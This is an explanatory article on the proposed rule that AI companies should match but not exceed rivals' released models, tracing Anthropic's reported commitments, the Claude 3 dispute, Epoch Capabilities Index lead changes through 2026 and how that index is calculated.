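# Matching or leading: how to judge AI model launches when rivals overtake each other within weeks

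## The idea of matching rivals without moving ahead of them

Frontier AI models are the most capable artificial intelligence systems at a given date. Most recent ones have been large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software and carry out longer tasks on instruction. Three American companies have led the field for most of the time since 2023. OpenAI makes the GPT series and the ChatGPT assistant, Google makes Gemini, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes Claude.

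The "frontier" is the highest capability that any AI model has reached at a given date, whether or not anyone outside the developer can use that model. The "public frontier" counts only released models, and it can lag behind the frontier because developers often finish a model months before they release it. A launch is when a company opens a model to outside users. It may be general availability, meaning that any person or business can sign up, or a restricted release, open only to customers or testers the company has chosen.

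Claims that one model beats another usually rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. MMLU covers undergraduate-level knowledge, GPQA covers graduate-level reasoning, and GSM8K covers basic mathematics. A model can beat a rival on one benchmark and trail it on another, so some organisations combine many results into a capability index. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, gives each model a single score on a scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (OpenAI, 2025) at 150.

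The proposed matching rule would allow a company to release a model as capable as its rivals' best released model, but not a more capable one. It would not restrict what the company trains in private. Some people who worry about the dangers of AI have wanted a company that shares their worry to follow this rule, and for some years a number of them believed that Anthropic had promised to.

### Why going first looks worse than catching up

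The case for the rule begins with a reason to build powerful models at all. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023, gives several. The most serious safety problems may appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety techniques work only on large models; one example is Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to follow a written set of principles. Researchers also need to see how well their methods work as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expected that only large models could provide convincing evidence of it.

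Anthropic acknowledged that this reasoning involves a trade-off. Safety research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. But if the most careful developers stay too far behind, they end up studying systems that no longer resemble the ones that matter. The company called its position a balancing act and offered no formula for it.

One possible rule is that a company may match its rivals' models but not surpass them. When a company releases a model that only equals what a rival already sells, the public frontier stays where it was and customers gain a second supplier. A more capable model shows rivals what is now possible and threatens to take their customers, which gives them a reason to rush out their own next model, perhaps with less testing. Someone worried about this pressure can therefore tolerate a company that only matches its rivals, which still earns revenue and keeps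 its researchers working on relevant systems, but object to one that moves ahead.

The asymmetry between matching and leading is real but imperfect. A strong second product also takes customers, and a leader may speed up simply because its advantage has vanished. A company that follows the rule also relies on others to break it, because if every company followed it, nobody would go first and the public frontier would stop advancing.

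### The model that Anthropic kept back

Anthropic's one clear act of restraint came before ChatGPT was released. By its own account in *Core views*, Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research rather than deploy it publicly. It later began deploying Claude on the grounds that "the gap between it and the public state of the art is smaller".

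That sentence is the closest thing to a matching rule in Anthropic's early published writing. The context implies that Claude had been ahead of anything the public could use. The gap had narrowed, but Anthropic did not claim that it had closed. Taken literally, the company was describing the launch of a model that might still have been somewhat better than its released rivals, which a strict matching rule forbids. At the time, a commenter discussing *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* on LessWrong, a public forum used by many people who work on AI risk, observed that Claude seemed to have come out as an advance on the public state of the art. The commenter then suggested that Claude might be ahead of released models but not of what other companies held privately. That would be consistent with a promise not to move the frontier as a whole, but it would still break a promise about the public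 frontier, which is the one that customers, investors and rival managers can see.

Nearly three years later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a fuller version on entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath's podcast. According to NDTV, Amodei said that Anthropic had an early Claude before ChatGPT existed, but held it back for fear of starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build such systems safely. Once "someone else did" release one, the race had begun and Anthropic felt free to follow. He thought the delay had probably gained the world a few months, but that it had been very expensive and Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI because of it.

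The two accounts are compatible but differ in emphasis. In 2023 Anthropic wrote about research priorities and a narrowing gap. Amodei later named a rival's launch as the trigger, which is much closer to the matching rule. But he was describing a single decision, which he called a "one-time overhang", and he did so years afterwards in a way that reflects well on his company. Nobody can check the estimate of a few months, because it depends on what OpenAI and Google would have done if 2022 had gone differently.

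Outside analysts did take the delay seriously. In October 2023 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published a brief on "costly signals", meaning statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if the sender backs down. The brief, co-written by Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, included a case study of how companies signal through the release of language models, and it presented Anthropic's wait as a sign of restraint. It put commitments made before an audience in a separate category, "tying hands". Anthropic had given something up by waiting in 2022, but it had not committed itself to holding back in the future.

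### What Anthropic said, and to whom

No public written commitment to the matching rule is known. In the passage of *Core views* that critics quote most often, Anthropic writes that it does not wish to advance the rate of progress in AI capabilities. In context, this wish is given as a reason why the company generally does not publish its capabilities research, not as a rule about launches. *Core views* also announces planned commitments to develop models beyond a certain capability threshold only if Anthropic could meet safety standards, and to let an outside organisation evaluate its models. That threshold does not depend on what rivals have released.

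All the more specific evidence comes from people's accounts of conversations. The earliest is hearsay from March 2023 or soon after, when a commenter under *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* reported that an unnamed Anthropic employee had recently said "something like" this: the company wanted to stay near the front of the pack so that its research remained relevant, but not at the actual front, so as not to accelerate the race. The commenter thought the strategy was plausibly reasonable but doubted its net effect on the race.

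In March 2024, the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who has followed large language models closely since their beginnings, described a long talk with Amodei in late October 2022, about a month before ChatGPT appeared. The description is in a comment on the LessWrong thread *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4*. By Gwern's account, Anthropic would invest heavily in scaling and build models at or beyond the frontier for its own safety research. It would release only second-best models, wait for someone else to release a better one, and then catch up. This would keep Anthropic relevant without feeding the race.

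Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, prompted Gwern to speak. Moskovitz had also come away from a conversation with Amodei believing there was a commitment, in his case "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". That wording appears in the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, from June 2024, when Anthropic released the model. It is unclear when Moskovitz and Amodei spoke. A participant in the LessWrong thread asked whether it was before or after September 2023, when Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the development of stronger models to safety measures. The timing matters because a statement made before a written policy is easier to regard as superseded.

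These witnesses should be taken seriously, and two people with little in common heard much the same thing, but there are reasons for caution. Gwern called it an impression and wrote it down about seventeen months after the event, in reply to someone else's report of a similar one. Gwern also argued that Anthropic's conduct supported it, since Claude 1 and Claude 2 "always seemed to match that policy" and Claude 2 was substantially weaker than GPT-4. But Anthropic's releases would have looked the same if it could not yet build a better model than GPT-4.

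Anthropic employees' recollections differ. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, wrote in the same thread that he had tried to understand its strategy before he joined and never gathered that it would refrain from advancing the state of the art. He had understood only that Anthropic would think carefully about when to release and would advance capabilities for the purpose of safety work. Another employee, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, has said that Anthropic wanted to avoid "making things worse (advancing capabilities, race dynamics, etc)". *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* quotes him in a footnote to its conclusion that such restraint was "definitely Anthropic's vibe around 2022" but not a hard public commitment. That seems about right on the evidence, since Anthropic published neither the intention that some people heard nor the promise that others did.

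Investors may have heard something different. Participants in the Claude 3 thread quoted a leaked pitch deck in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. Several thought this was incompatible with a plan to stay second. Gwern argued that a company can hold a decisive lead in its laboratory and still release only what its rivals have already matched. The unreleased model would still deter newcomers, who know that the company could release it or cut prices as soon as they arrived. The argument is logically sound, but as another participant replied, it is hard to imagine a company asking for billions of dollars on the understanding that it will never sell a product substantially better than its main competitor's.

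The reports also differ on what the rule allows, which has received less attention than whether anyone broke it. "Second-best" excludes a tie, and "near the front but not at the front" probably does too. The matching rule as defined above permits a tie but not a lead. Moskovitz's version is the most permissive, because the word "meaningfully" lets a company go slightly ahead. A launch could therefore satisfy his version while breaking Gwern's.

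### The dispute over Claude 3

That launch came on 4 March 2024, when Anthropic announced the Claude 3 family in three sizes, in ascending order of capability: Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic said Opus outperformed its peers on most of the common benchmarks and was "leading the frontier of general intelligence". It also hypothesised that being at the frontier is the most effective way to steer the course of AI, which seems at odds with the earlier talk of hanging back. Slashdot's *Anthropic Releases New Version of Claude That Beats GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra* relayed a press judgement that the model set a new high mark, "at least on paper", for commercially available conversational AI.

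In *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4*, the LessWrong user LawrenceC found that Anthropic had, with one exception, compared Claude 3 Opus with the original GPT-4 of March 2023, although OpenAI had since released an improved version, GPT-4 Turbo. The November 2023 version of Turbo beat Opus on every benchmark for which LawrenceC could find scores for both. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that engineers had reported higher scores for a newer Turbo model. Opus probably led on GPQA, since it had beaten an older GPT-4 by a large margin, but nobody had yet tested Turbo on that benchmark. Another participant ran 267 *New York Times* Connections puzzles, in which the player sorts words into hidden groups. GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0, Opus 27.3 and the next model 17.7.

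Critics in the thread argued that Anthropic had misled people whether or not Claude 3 outperformed its peers. If it did not, the announcement was misleading, and if it did, the company had let people believe it would not release such a model. The commenter who made this argument conceded that Anthropic had never, as far as anyone could tell, publicly said it would not push the frontier, so the complaint was about what the company had implied. In interviews, Amodei had taken credit for not causing the acceleration of late 2022 and had spoken of doing safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". Listeners drew the obvious conclusion that Anthropic would not push the frontier, and the company, which benefited from their goodwill, did not correct them. One defender saw no such implication in the same quotations and argued that, if these were the most damning available, the forum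 had been engaged in wishful thinking while Anthropic's statements had been fairly clear throughout.

LawrenceC argued instead that most of Anthropic's statements amounted to a commitment to stay on the frontier, and that the belief that it meant to stay behind had grown up around them. Even so, LawrenceC thought Claude 3 arguably passed the stricter test of staying behind. A company that matches what OpenAI released a year earlier is still behind, on this argument, because OpenAI had kept scaling and would no doubt soon release something stronger. After a day of working with Opus, LawrenceC partly revised this view, saying that the model had noticeable advantages over GPT-4 that the benchmarks missed and did advance the frontier at least a little. A day's use is thin evidence, but the change of mind carries some weight because LawrenceC had compiled the benchmark table.

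The blogger Zvi (2024) reached a similar view in *On Claude 3.0*. Two days after the launch, he put Opus in the same class as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Advanced, and thought it could plausibly be the best model for many practical uses. He remembered hearing many times that Anthropic would not push the frontier, but when he looked for a source, he could not find one.

Over the following weeks, new evidence made Anthropic look stronger as a developer but less like a company that only matched its rivals. Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of competing models, had ranked some version of GPT-4 first since May 2023. Slashdot's *Claude 3 Surpasses GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena for the First Time* reports that Opus took first place in late March. Claude 3 now led on users' preferences, although someone judging by the published benchmarks could still call it a match or less.

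On the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers had supported Anthropic because of its stated concern for safety, the user MathiasKirkBonde asked what would have to be true if Amodei meant what he said. In *Does Claude-3 push capabilities?* he suggested that Anthropic might no longer regard improved chatbots as the frontier. On that view, it would do no harm if Claude 3 provoked OpenAI into releasing GPT-4.5 sooner, because one more refined language model does not meaningfully raise any specific risk. A reply distinguished the frontier of benchmark scores from the frontier of danger, and said Claude 3 might have advanced the first while leaving the danger close to zero, as it was before the launch.

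The distinction is useful, but it has weaknesses as a defence of the launch. It depends on current models being harmless, which must stop being true at some point if the worries behind the rule are sound. It also ignores the effect on rivals, which is why people wanted the rule. A harmless model still shortens the time available for safety work if it brings later models forward. And if a company may decide after each launch that the real frontier lies elsewhere, no launch can count as breaking its promise.

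Other critics cared less about who was ahead, so a launch that only matched rivals would do little to reassure them. In *Anthropic Announces new S.O.T.A. Claude 3* (2024), one of them granted for the sake of argument that Anthropic had to stay in the race, but complained that it was not using its position to call for a worldwide, government-enforced pause or to seek an agreement with other companies to slow down.

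Anthropic issued no public clarification in the months that followed, which the June post called disappointing. One more piece of hearsay comes from a commenter under *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, who wrote of having asked Anthropic directly whether it had a policy of not releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. According to the commenter, Anthropic said it had no such policy and believed that Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond the state of the art when it came out. The commenter did not say who at Anthropic had answered, or in what setting. If the report is accurate, Claude 3 cannot be defended as a release that Anthropic thought only matched its rivals. The report does not settle what Amodei told Moskovitz or Gwern, because Anthropic could truthfully say in 2024 that it had no such policy even if its chief executive had described one in 2022.

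Another commenter in that thread concluded that people should treat any AI company's statement of this kind as a report of what the company currently expects to want, unless someone could sue or fine it for doing otherwise. That is sensible advice for anyone deciding whether to rely on such a promise, but it doesn't settle whether a better-drafted promise could have worked.

### What nobody had defined

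Even if Anthropic had published the rule in 2022, in Gwern's wording or Moskovitz's, the argument over Claude 3 would have gone much the same way, because neither version defines the terms the participants disagreed about.

A rule against exceeding a rival has to name the measure used to compare the models. Opus, for example, trailed GPT-4 Turbo on the benchmarks for which both had scores, but it probably led on GPQA and rose to first place with users within a month. The rule also has to state how far ahead a launch may come out and still count as a match. Otherwise the company can interpret "meaningfully" however it needs to.

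Whether a launch counts as following also depends on timing. Claude 3 came almost a year after the original GPT-4, which makes Anthropic look like a patient follower, but only about four months after the GPT-4 Turbo of November 2023. If two companies release equal models a week apart, the later one must have finished nearly all its work before it saw the other's launch, so it hardly waited at all. The rule therefore needs a lag window, meaning a minimum time that a rival's model must have been available before a launch that equals it counts as following.

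Knowledge is the hardest of these to determine. LawrenceC's defence rested partly on an unreleased OpenAI model whose release date and strength nobody outside OpenAI knew. If a stronger rival model is about to appear, a company that launches first moves the public frontier forward by only a few weeks, and its launch may do little harm. But the company has to judge this in advance, from whatever it knows of its competitor's plans, and a company that wants to launch has a strong incentive to believe that its competitor is about to launch too.

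## How the lead changed hands among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, led the Epoch Capabilities Index for roughly a year. During that time, a rival that wanted to match the best released model without passing it had a fixed target. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI in *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

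The lead has changed hands 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus displaced GPT-4 in February 2024, according to a count by Epoch researcher Jaeho Lee reported in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median time on top was about seven weeks. The Decoder concluded that GPT-4 was so far ahead at launch that rivals needed a year to reach it, and that competition has become much fiercer since. GPT-4's lead also lasted because OpenAI itself released nothing better during that year. Its GPT-4 Turbo of November 2023 scores 125.98 on the index, slightly below the original GPT-4.

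A later table from Epoch AI, with data as of 1 September 2026, lists 17 new records after GPT-4's, including Claude 3 Opus's. Thirteen of the 17 were set in 2024 and 2025. The 16 models that had taken first place and lost it by June 2026 held it for a median of 48 days.

| Date in Epoch's table | Model | Company | ECI score | Days until the next record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 126.51 | 40 |
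| 9 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo (April version) | OpenAI | 127.61 | 34 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | 128.80 | 38 |
| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 130.00 | 84 |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | OpenAI | 136.64 | 96 |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 142.67 | 104 |
| 31 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 144.63 | 16 |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.06 | 55 |
| 10 June 2025 | o3-pro | OpenAI | 147.51 | 58 |
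| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.00 | 61 |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.29 | 42 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.06 | 23 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 155.07 | 56 |

Most new leaders raised the record only slightly. Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 by 0.32 points, well within the index's margin of error, and GPT-5 Pro passed GPT-5 by 0.29. The two large gains came in late 2024, when o1-mini and then o1 each raised the record by more than six points. These were early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch estimates that the record has risen by 14 points a year since they appeared, while models without this ability had been improving by 6. At the faster rate, a company that aimed to match the best released model but finished seven weeks late, the length of a typical tenure, would fall short by about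 two points, or just under.

On Epoch's index, which uses more tests and more recent ones than LawrenceC's comparison, Claude 3 Opus scores half a point higher than the November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo. By this measure, Anthropic did take the lead in early 2024, though very narrowly, and lost it after 40 days.

### OpenAI often overtook itself

In eight of the table's 17 lead changes, OpenAI replaced one of its own models. The other nine were between companies, and eight of those came in 2024 and 2025. Neither Anthropic nor Google replaced its own model in first place. Each time one of them took the lead in those two years, OpenAI took it back before that company released a stronger model.

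| Company in front | From | Days in front |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 200 |
| Google | 31 March 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 216 |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | at least 84 |

Two of OpenAI's periods in the lead lasted more than six months, and a third lasted almost exactly six months. OpenAI led for 668 of the 831 days between the launches of Claude 3 Opus and Claude Fable 5, or 80 per cent of the time. Anthropic led for 15 per cent and Google for 5 per cent. No other company led, although xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.6 points of the record in July 2025.

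OpenAI led Epoch's index for all but 39 days of 2025, and Anthropic never led that year. Rivals took the lead from OpenAI only twice, and OpenAI regained it within 16 days the first time and 23 the second. On the first day of 2026, Axios' *2026 is AI's "show me the money" year* (2026) described "frequent leapfrogging" among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others over the previous year. This common picture of the race fits the index only in the sense that new models kept beating old ones.

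The company count shows which companies a matching rule would have constrained. The leader has nobody to match, so for most of this period the rule would have stopped OpenAI from releasing anything better than it already had, while leaving Anthropic and Google room to catch up. The model count shows how long a follower's target stayed the same. During OpenAI's 216 days in the lead, the record rose from 147.06 to 150.29 in three steps. A rival that set out in April 2025 to equal o3 and succeeded in October would have released a model three points behind the record.

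None of Anthropic's models led the index from 12 September 2024 to 9 June 2026, nearly 21 months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored less than a point below o1, and Claude Opus 4, released that May, scored four points below o3. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 154.98, just below the 155.07 of the best model already on sale. A company committed to the matching rule might have had a similar record, but so might one that tried to lead and failed, or one that focused on abilities the index captures poorly. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

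### Two editions of the same index

The dates and scores above come from one edition of Epoch AI's table, and Epoch revises them as it adds benchmarks and corrects entries. An earlier edition, which covered models up to December 2025, has a slightly different order of leaders.

The two editions differ most on the summer of 2024. The earlier one gives Gemini 1.5 Pro a score of 132.32 and a date of 24 May 2024, so Google leads from that day until September and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130, never reaches first place. The later edition lists a May version of Gemini 1.5 Pro at 127.17 and a September version at 132.69. The earlier edition apparently attached the September model's ability to the May model's date. The later order is therefore the better guide, but for a time Epoch's data showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind Google, when on the corrected data it led.

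The two editions also differ on who led at the end of 2025. In the earlier one, Google is still ahead, with Gemini 3 Pro at 153.99 and GPT-5.2 at 152.03. In the later one, GPT-5.2 leads Gemini 3 Pro by a quarter of a point. The later edition also adds GPT-5.2 Pro, OpenAI's most expensive product, which leads Gemini 3 Pro by two points, so the gap between the companies depends partly on whether the table includes it.

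Smaller discrepancies in release dates change how long each company led. Epoch dates Gemini 2.5 Pro to 31 March 2025 in one edition and 9 April in the other, which gives Google a lead of either 16 days or seven. It dates Claude 3 Opus to 29 February 2024, four days before Anthropic announced it, and the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo to 25 January 2024. An error of a few days can halve a short lead but hardly matters to one of 200 days. The broad result is the same either way. Even with the earlier edition's dates and scores, Google led for only about seven weeks of 2025 and OpenAI led for the rest.

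### Faster rotation in late 2024

OpenAI's 200-day lead on the combined index began with o1-mini in September 2024, but people following the field that autumn could easily have missed it. Reasoning models were new and slower to answer, and among ordinary models, which Epoch analyses separately, the lead changed hands quickly. Google's September version of Gemini 1.5 Pro passed Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 24 September, and an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet retook the lead for Anthropic 28 days later. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash passed that after another 50 days, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took the lead from Google on 27 February 2025. All three companies had led among ordinary models within about five months.

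The lead changed even faster in rankings based on human preference. On Chatbot Arena, an experimental version of Google's Gemini took first place around the middle of November 2024, an updated version of OpenAI's GPT-4o retook it on about 20 November, and a newer experimental Gemini moved ahead again almost immediately.

That GPT-4o scored 129.36 on Epoch's index, far below the record. It was about seven points behind o1-mini and slightly behind the Claude 3.5 Sonnet of the previous June. OpenAI could please Arena voters with a revised chatbot while its most capable systems were in a different product. Under a matching rule based on the Arena, the target would have moved from Google to OpenAI and back in that one week, faster than any company could plan a launch. On Epoch's index, the target was an OpenAI model from September to the end of March.

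### Three flagships in 23 days

In Epoch's data for 2025, the three companies came closest to a three-way contest at the end of the year. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 13 November, and it scored slightly lower than GPT-5, released in August. Google launched Gemini 3 on 18 November. According to Newsmax's *Google Launches Gemini 3, Embeds It to Search* (2025), a Reuters report, Google's executives highlighted its lead on several industry leaderboards, and Google put a new model into its search engine on launch day for the first time. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

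Only two of these launches set a record on the index. Gemini 3 Pro raised the record by nearly three points and GPT-5.2 Pro by another two. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.97, almost exactly level with GPT-5 but three points behind Gemini 3 Pro, which had come out six days earlier. It was clearly behind the best model available on the day of its launch, but would have looked like a match for the best model available a week before.

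OpenAI's response to Gemini 3 shows the pressure that advocates of matching worry about. According to Storyboard18's *OpenAI fast-tracks GPT-5.2 launch after internal 'code red'*, insiders described an urgent push in early December to speed up development in response to Google's model, and chief executive Sam Altman paused non-core projects to move staff onto the company's models. GPT-5.2 came out 23 days after Gemini 3. OpenAI must have done most of the work before Google's launch, so Gemini 3 can have brought the date forward only to a limited extent. Altman said on the day of the release that Gemini 3 had affected OpenAI's internal performance metrics less than he had feared. Still, a rival's lead seems to have changed what OpenAI worked on and when it released its model.

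### The record in 2026

OpenAI also set the first three records of 2026. GPT-5.3 Codex reached 156.22 on 5 February, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 158.55 on 5 March, and GPT-5.5 Pro reached 161.71 on 23 April.

By then Anthropic had a strong model that most customers could not use. In April it announced a restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, which could find software vulnerabilities on its own. Epoch AI noted in July that partners in a programme called Project Glasswing had already been using it to find and fix bugs. Mythos Preview has no entry in Epoch's September table. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which it described as a Mythos-class model made safe for general use.

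Fable 5 gave Anthropic first place on the index for the first time since Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It led GPT-5.5 Pro by about one point. ProPakistani (2026) reported initial scores of 161 and 160, and Epoch's September table lists 162.48 and 161.71. Anthropic then suspended access to Fable 5 after a directive from the US government. During the suspension, the best generally available model was again GPT-5.5 Pro, which had been out since April. Epoch's table records when a model was released but not whether it was later withdrawn.

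The next two major launches did not raise the record. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July after staggering its rollout at the US government's request, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Its strongest version, Sol, scored 161.06. Claude Opus 5, launched on 24 July, scored 161.59. Both were slightly below GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5, but the scores are too close to show that any of the four is clearly better than the others. Fable 5 still held the record on 1 September, 84 days after its launch.

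On that day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra two days later. Mint's *Was this really a watershed week in the history of AI?* describes people on Instagram who commemorated the first launch like a moon landing and called the second a watershed 48 hours later, apparently having forgotten the first. Whichever model was stronger, neither company could have built its launch as a response to the other's. On 22 September, in the same month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two smaller GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna.

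The clearest published ranking for the rest of the autumn is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently and combines the results into its own score. Its scores are on a different scale from Epoch's, so the two can't be joined into one series. Google unveiled Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, two weeks after Gemini 4 Argon. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Carbon*, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai said that Carbon ranked first on the index with 59 points. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 ranked below it.

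Few people could use Carbon at that point. Khaleej Times' *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model with cybersecurity focus* (2026) reports that Google first made it available to some cybersecurity defenders while it continued to test safeguards. Newsbricks' *Google Launches Gemini 4Carbon With Advanced AI Capabilities* (2026) reports that the wider release to paying subscribers and developers came on 10 November. Newsbricks is a minor outlet, so that date is less certain than the others.

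Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5.2 the day before, on 9 November, along with its sister model, Mythos 5.2. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, called them Anthropic's answer to GPT-6 Astra, which was then 67 days old, and reported the company's claim that they outperformed Astra at a lower price. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The Japanese outlet Mynavi News (2026), in *OpenAI Announces "Astra" and "Sol", the First GPT-6.2 Models*, reported scores on a slightly updated version of the Artificial Analysis index: 65 for Fable 5.2, 62 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 60 for Carbon. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released alongside Astra, scored 57, the same as the original GPT-6 Astra.

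Three companies launched flagships within 20 days, a little faster than in the cluster of late 2025. If Fable 5.2 took first place on the day it came out, Google had led for 12 days, all of them during Carbon's restricted release. Among models on general sale, Google's never led that autumn, because a stronger model was already available by the time Carbon reached ordinary subscribers.

OpenAI's launch was a follow on this index, since it beat Carbon but scored three points below Fable 5.2. A launch in that position can easily lead on the tests its maker chooses to advertise. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports a new high on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, with a score 5.5 points above Fable 5.2's at 5 per cent of the cost. Mynavi News adds that the comparison leaves out nine tasks on which Fable 5.2 had switched to a substitute model. OpenAI also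 said it believed the new Astra was the best model in the world for scientists.

### How often the companies launch

When the lead changed hands in twelve days, Anthropic was launching flagship models more often than earlier in the year, but OpenAI was not. The journalist Mark Sullivan (2026) compared their launches in *Fast Company* after those of 22 September. Anthropic's usual interval between flagship launches had shortened from 46 days in the first half of 2026 to 26 in the second half so far, while OpenAI's had lengthened from 46 days to 51. Up to that date, Anthropic had launched eight flagships in the year and OpenAI six.

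*A New Flagship Every Six Days on Average*, from the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026), used the same counts to calculate that the two companies together had produced a flagship every 19 days. It added at least 28 flagships from ten large Chinese developers, which brings the average for all twelve companies down to a little over six days. Most of these would not matter under a matching rule, because a model that trails the best by several points does not change the target. No Chinese model came near first place on Epoch's index in 2024, 2025 or the first eight months of 2026.

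Sullivan made a similar objection to the American figures. Many of the launches repackage an existing flagship, often at a new price, and the time between wholly new flagships barely changed during 2026 at either company. His examples from that week included GPT-6 Sol and Luna, faster and cheaper models that bring the advances of GPT-6 Astra to everyday use. He also cited Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic presented as equal to Fable 5.1 on most tasks and about 40 per cent cheaper to run than its own predecessor. One large advance can produce several cheaper or more specialised versions, so the number of launches is a poor measure of technical progress.

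The release dates support him. Anthropic launched new Opus models on 28 May, 24 July and 22 September, 57 and 60 days apart, and new Fable models on 9 June, 1 September and 9 November, 84 and 69 days apart. Neither series comes close to one model every 26 days. Much of the apparent acceleration came from running two series at once, with launches in one often falling between launches in the other. OpenAI's main launches from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra came 77, 56 and 75 days apart.

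Commercial considerations also affect release dates. Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Sullivan that AI companies schedule releases to protect their market share, secure business customers or shape investors' expectations. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public. Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook, which supplies data on private companies, said each would first have to show that its spending could produce success repeatedly, not just once. A company preparing to go public has reason to release a finished model while it can still claim first place. The lead typically lasts seven weeks, so waiting even a month or two may mean losing that claim.

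## When one model counts as better than another

A company can usually find a measure that supports its case, whether it wants to claim first place or to answer an accusation that it went too far. If everyone has agreed on a single measure and a margin, though, a launch can be compared with the highest score of any model that rivals have released by launch day. The launch exceeds the rivals if it scores higher by more than the margin, trails them if it scores lower by more than the margin, and matches them otherwise.

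Even with an exact definition, whether one model counts as better can depend on the measure. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's index in July 2026, two points above OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On Epoch's index, it scored about a tenth of a point below OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. With a margin of zero, Opus 5 exceeded Anthropic's rivals on the first index but trailed on the second. A margin of half a point would make the Epoch result a match and leave the other result unchanged.

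### How Epoch turns many benchmarks into one score

A benchmark separates models only within a limited range of ability. On a very hard mathematics test, two weak models both score zero, even if one is far better, and on an easy test, two strong models both score close to 100 per cent. Developers also report different benchmarks for different models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind Epoch's index, which puts these results on one scale. Google DeepMind, which makes some of the models the index ranks, paid for the work, and two of the five authors work there.

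The method gives each model a capability, C. It gives each benchmark a difficulty, D, on the same scale, and a slope, α, which measures how sharply scores rise as models improve. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is then

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This formula gives an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The curve flattens well above that point, so further gains in capability barely raise the score.

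Nobody can observe C, D or α directly, so the researchers estimated them all together. They chose the values that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones, with a small penalty on extreme values. They used 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and left out any model with three results or fewer. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models link their benchmarks.

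The fit determines only the relative positions of models and benchmarks. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty, or stretching the scale and shrinking the slopes to compensate, leaves the predictions unchanged. To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues gave an old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of zero and a slope of one. On this raw scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81, o3 2.51 and GPT-5 2.65. Epoch then shifts and stretches the scale to fit the public index's two fixed points, 130 and 150, which makes one raw unit worth about 24 points.

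The raw gap of 0.14 between o3 and GPT-5 is thus a little over three points. The same lead on the index can produce a large or small difference in scores, depending on the benchmark. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty equal to o3's capability, o3 would score 50 per cent. GPT-5 would score about 64 per cent if the benchmark's slope were 4, but only 53 or 54 per cent if it were 1.

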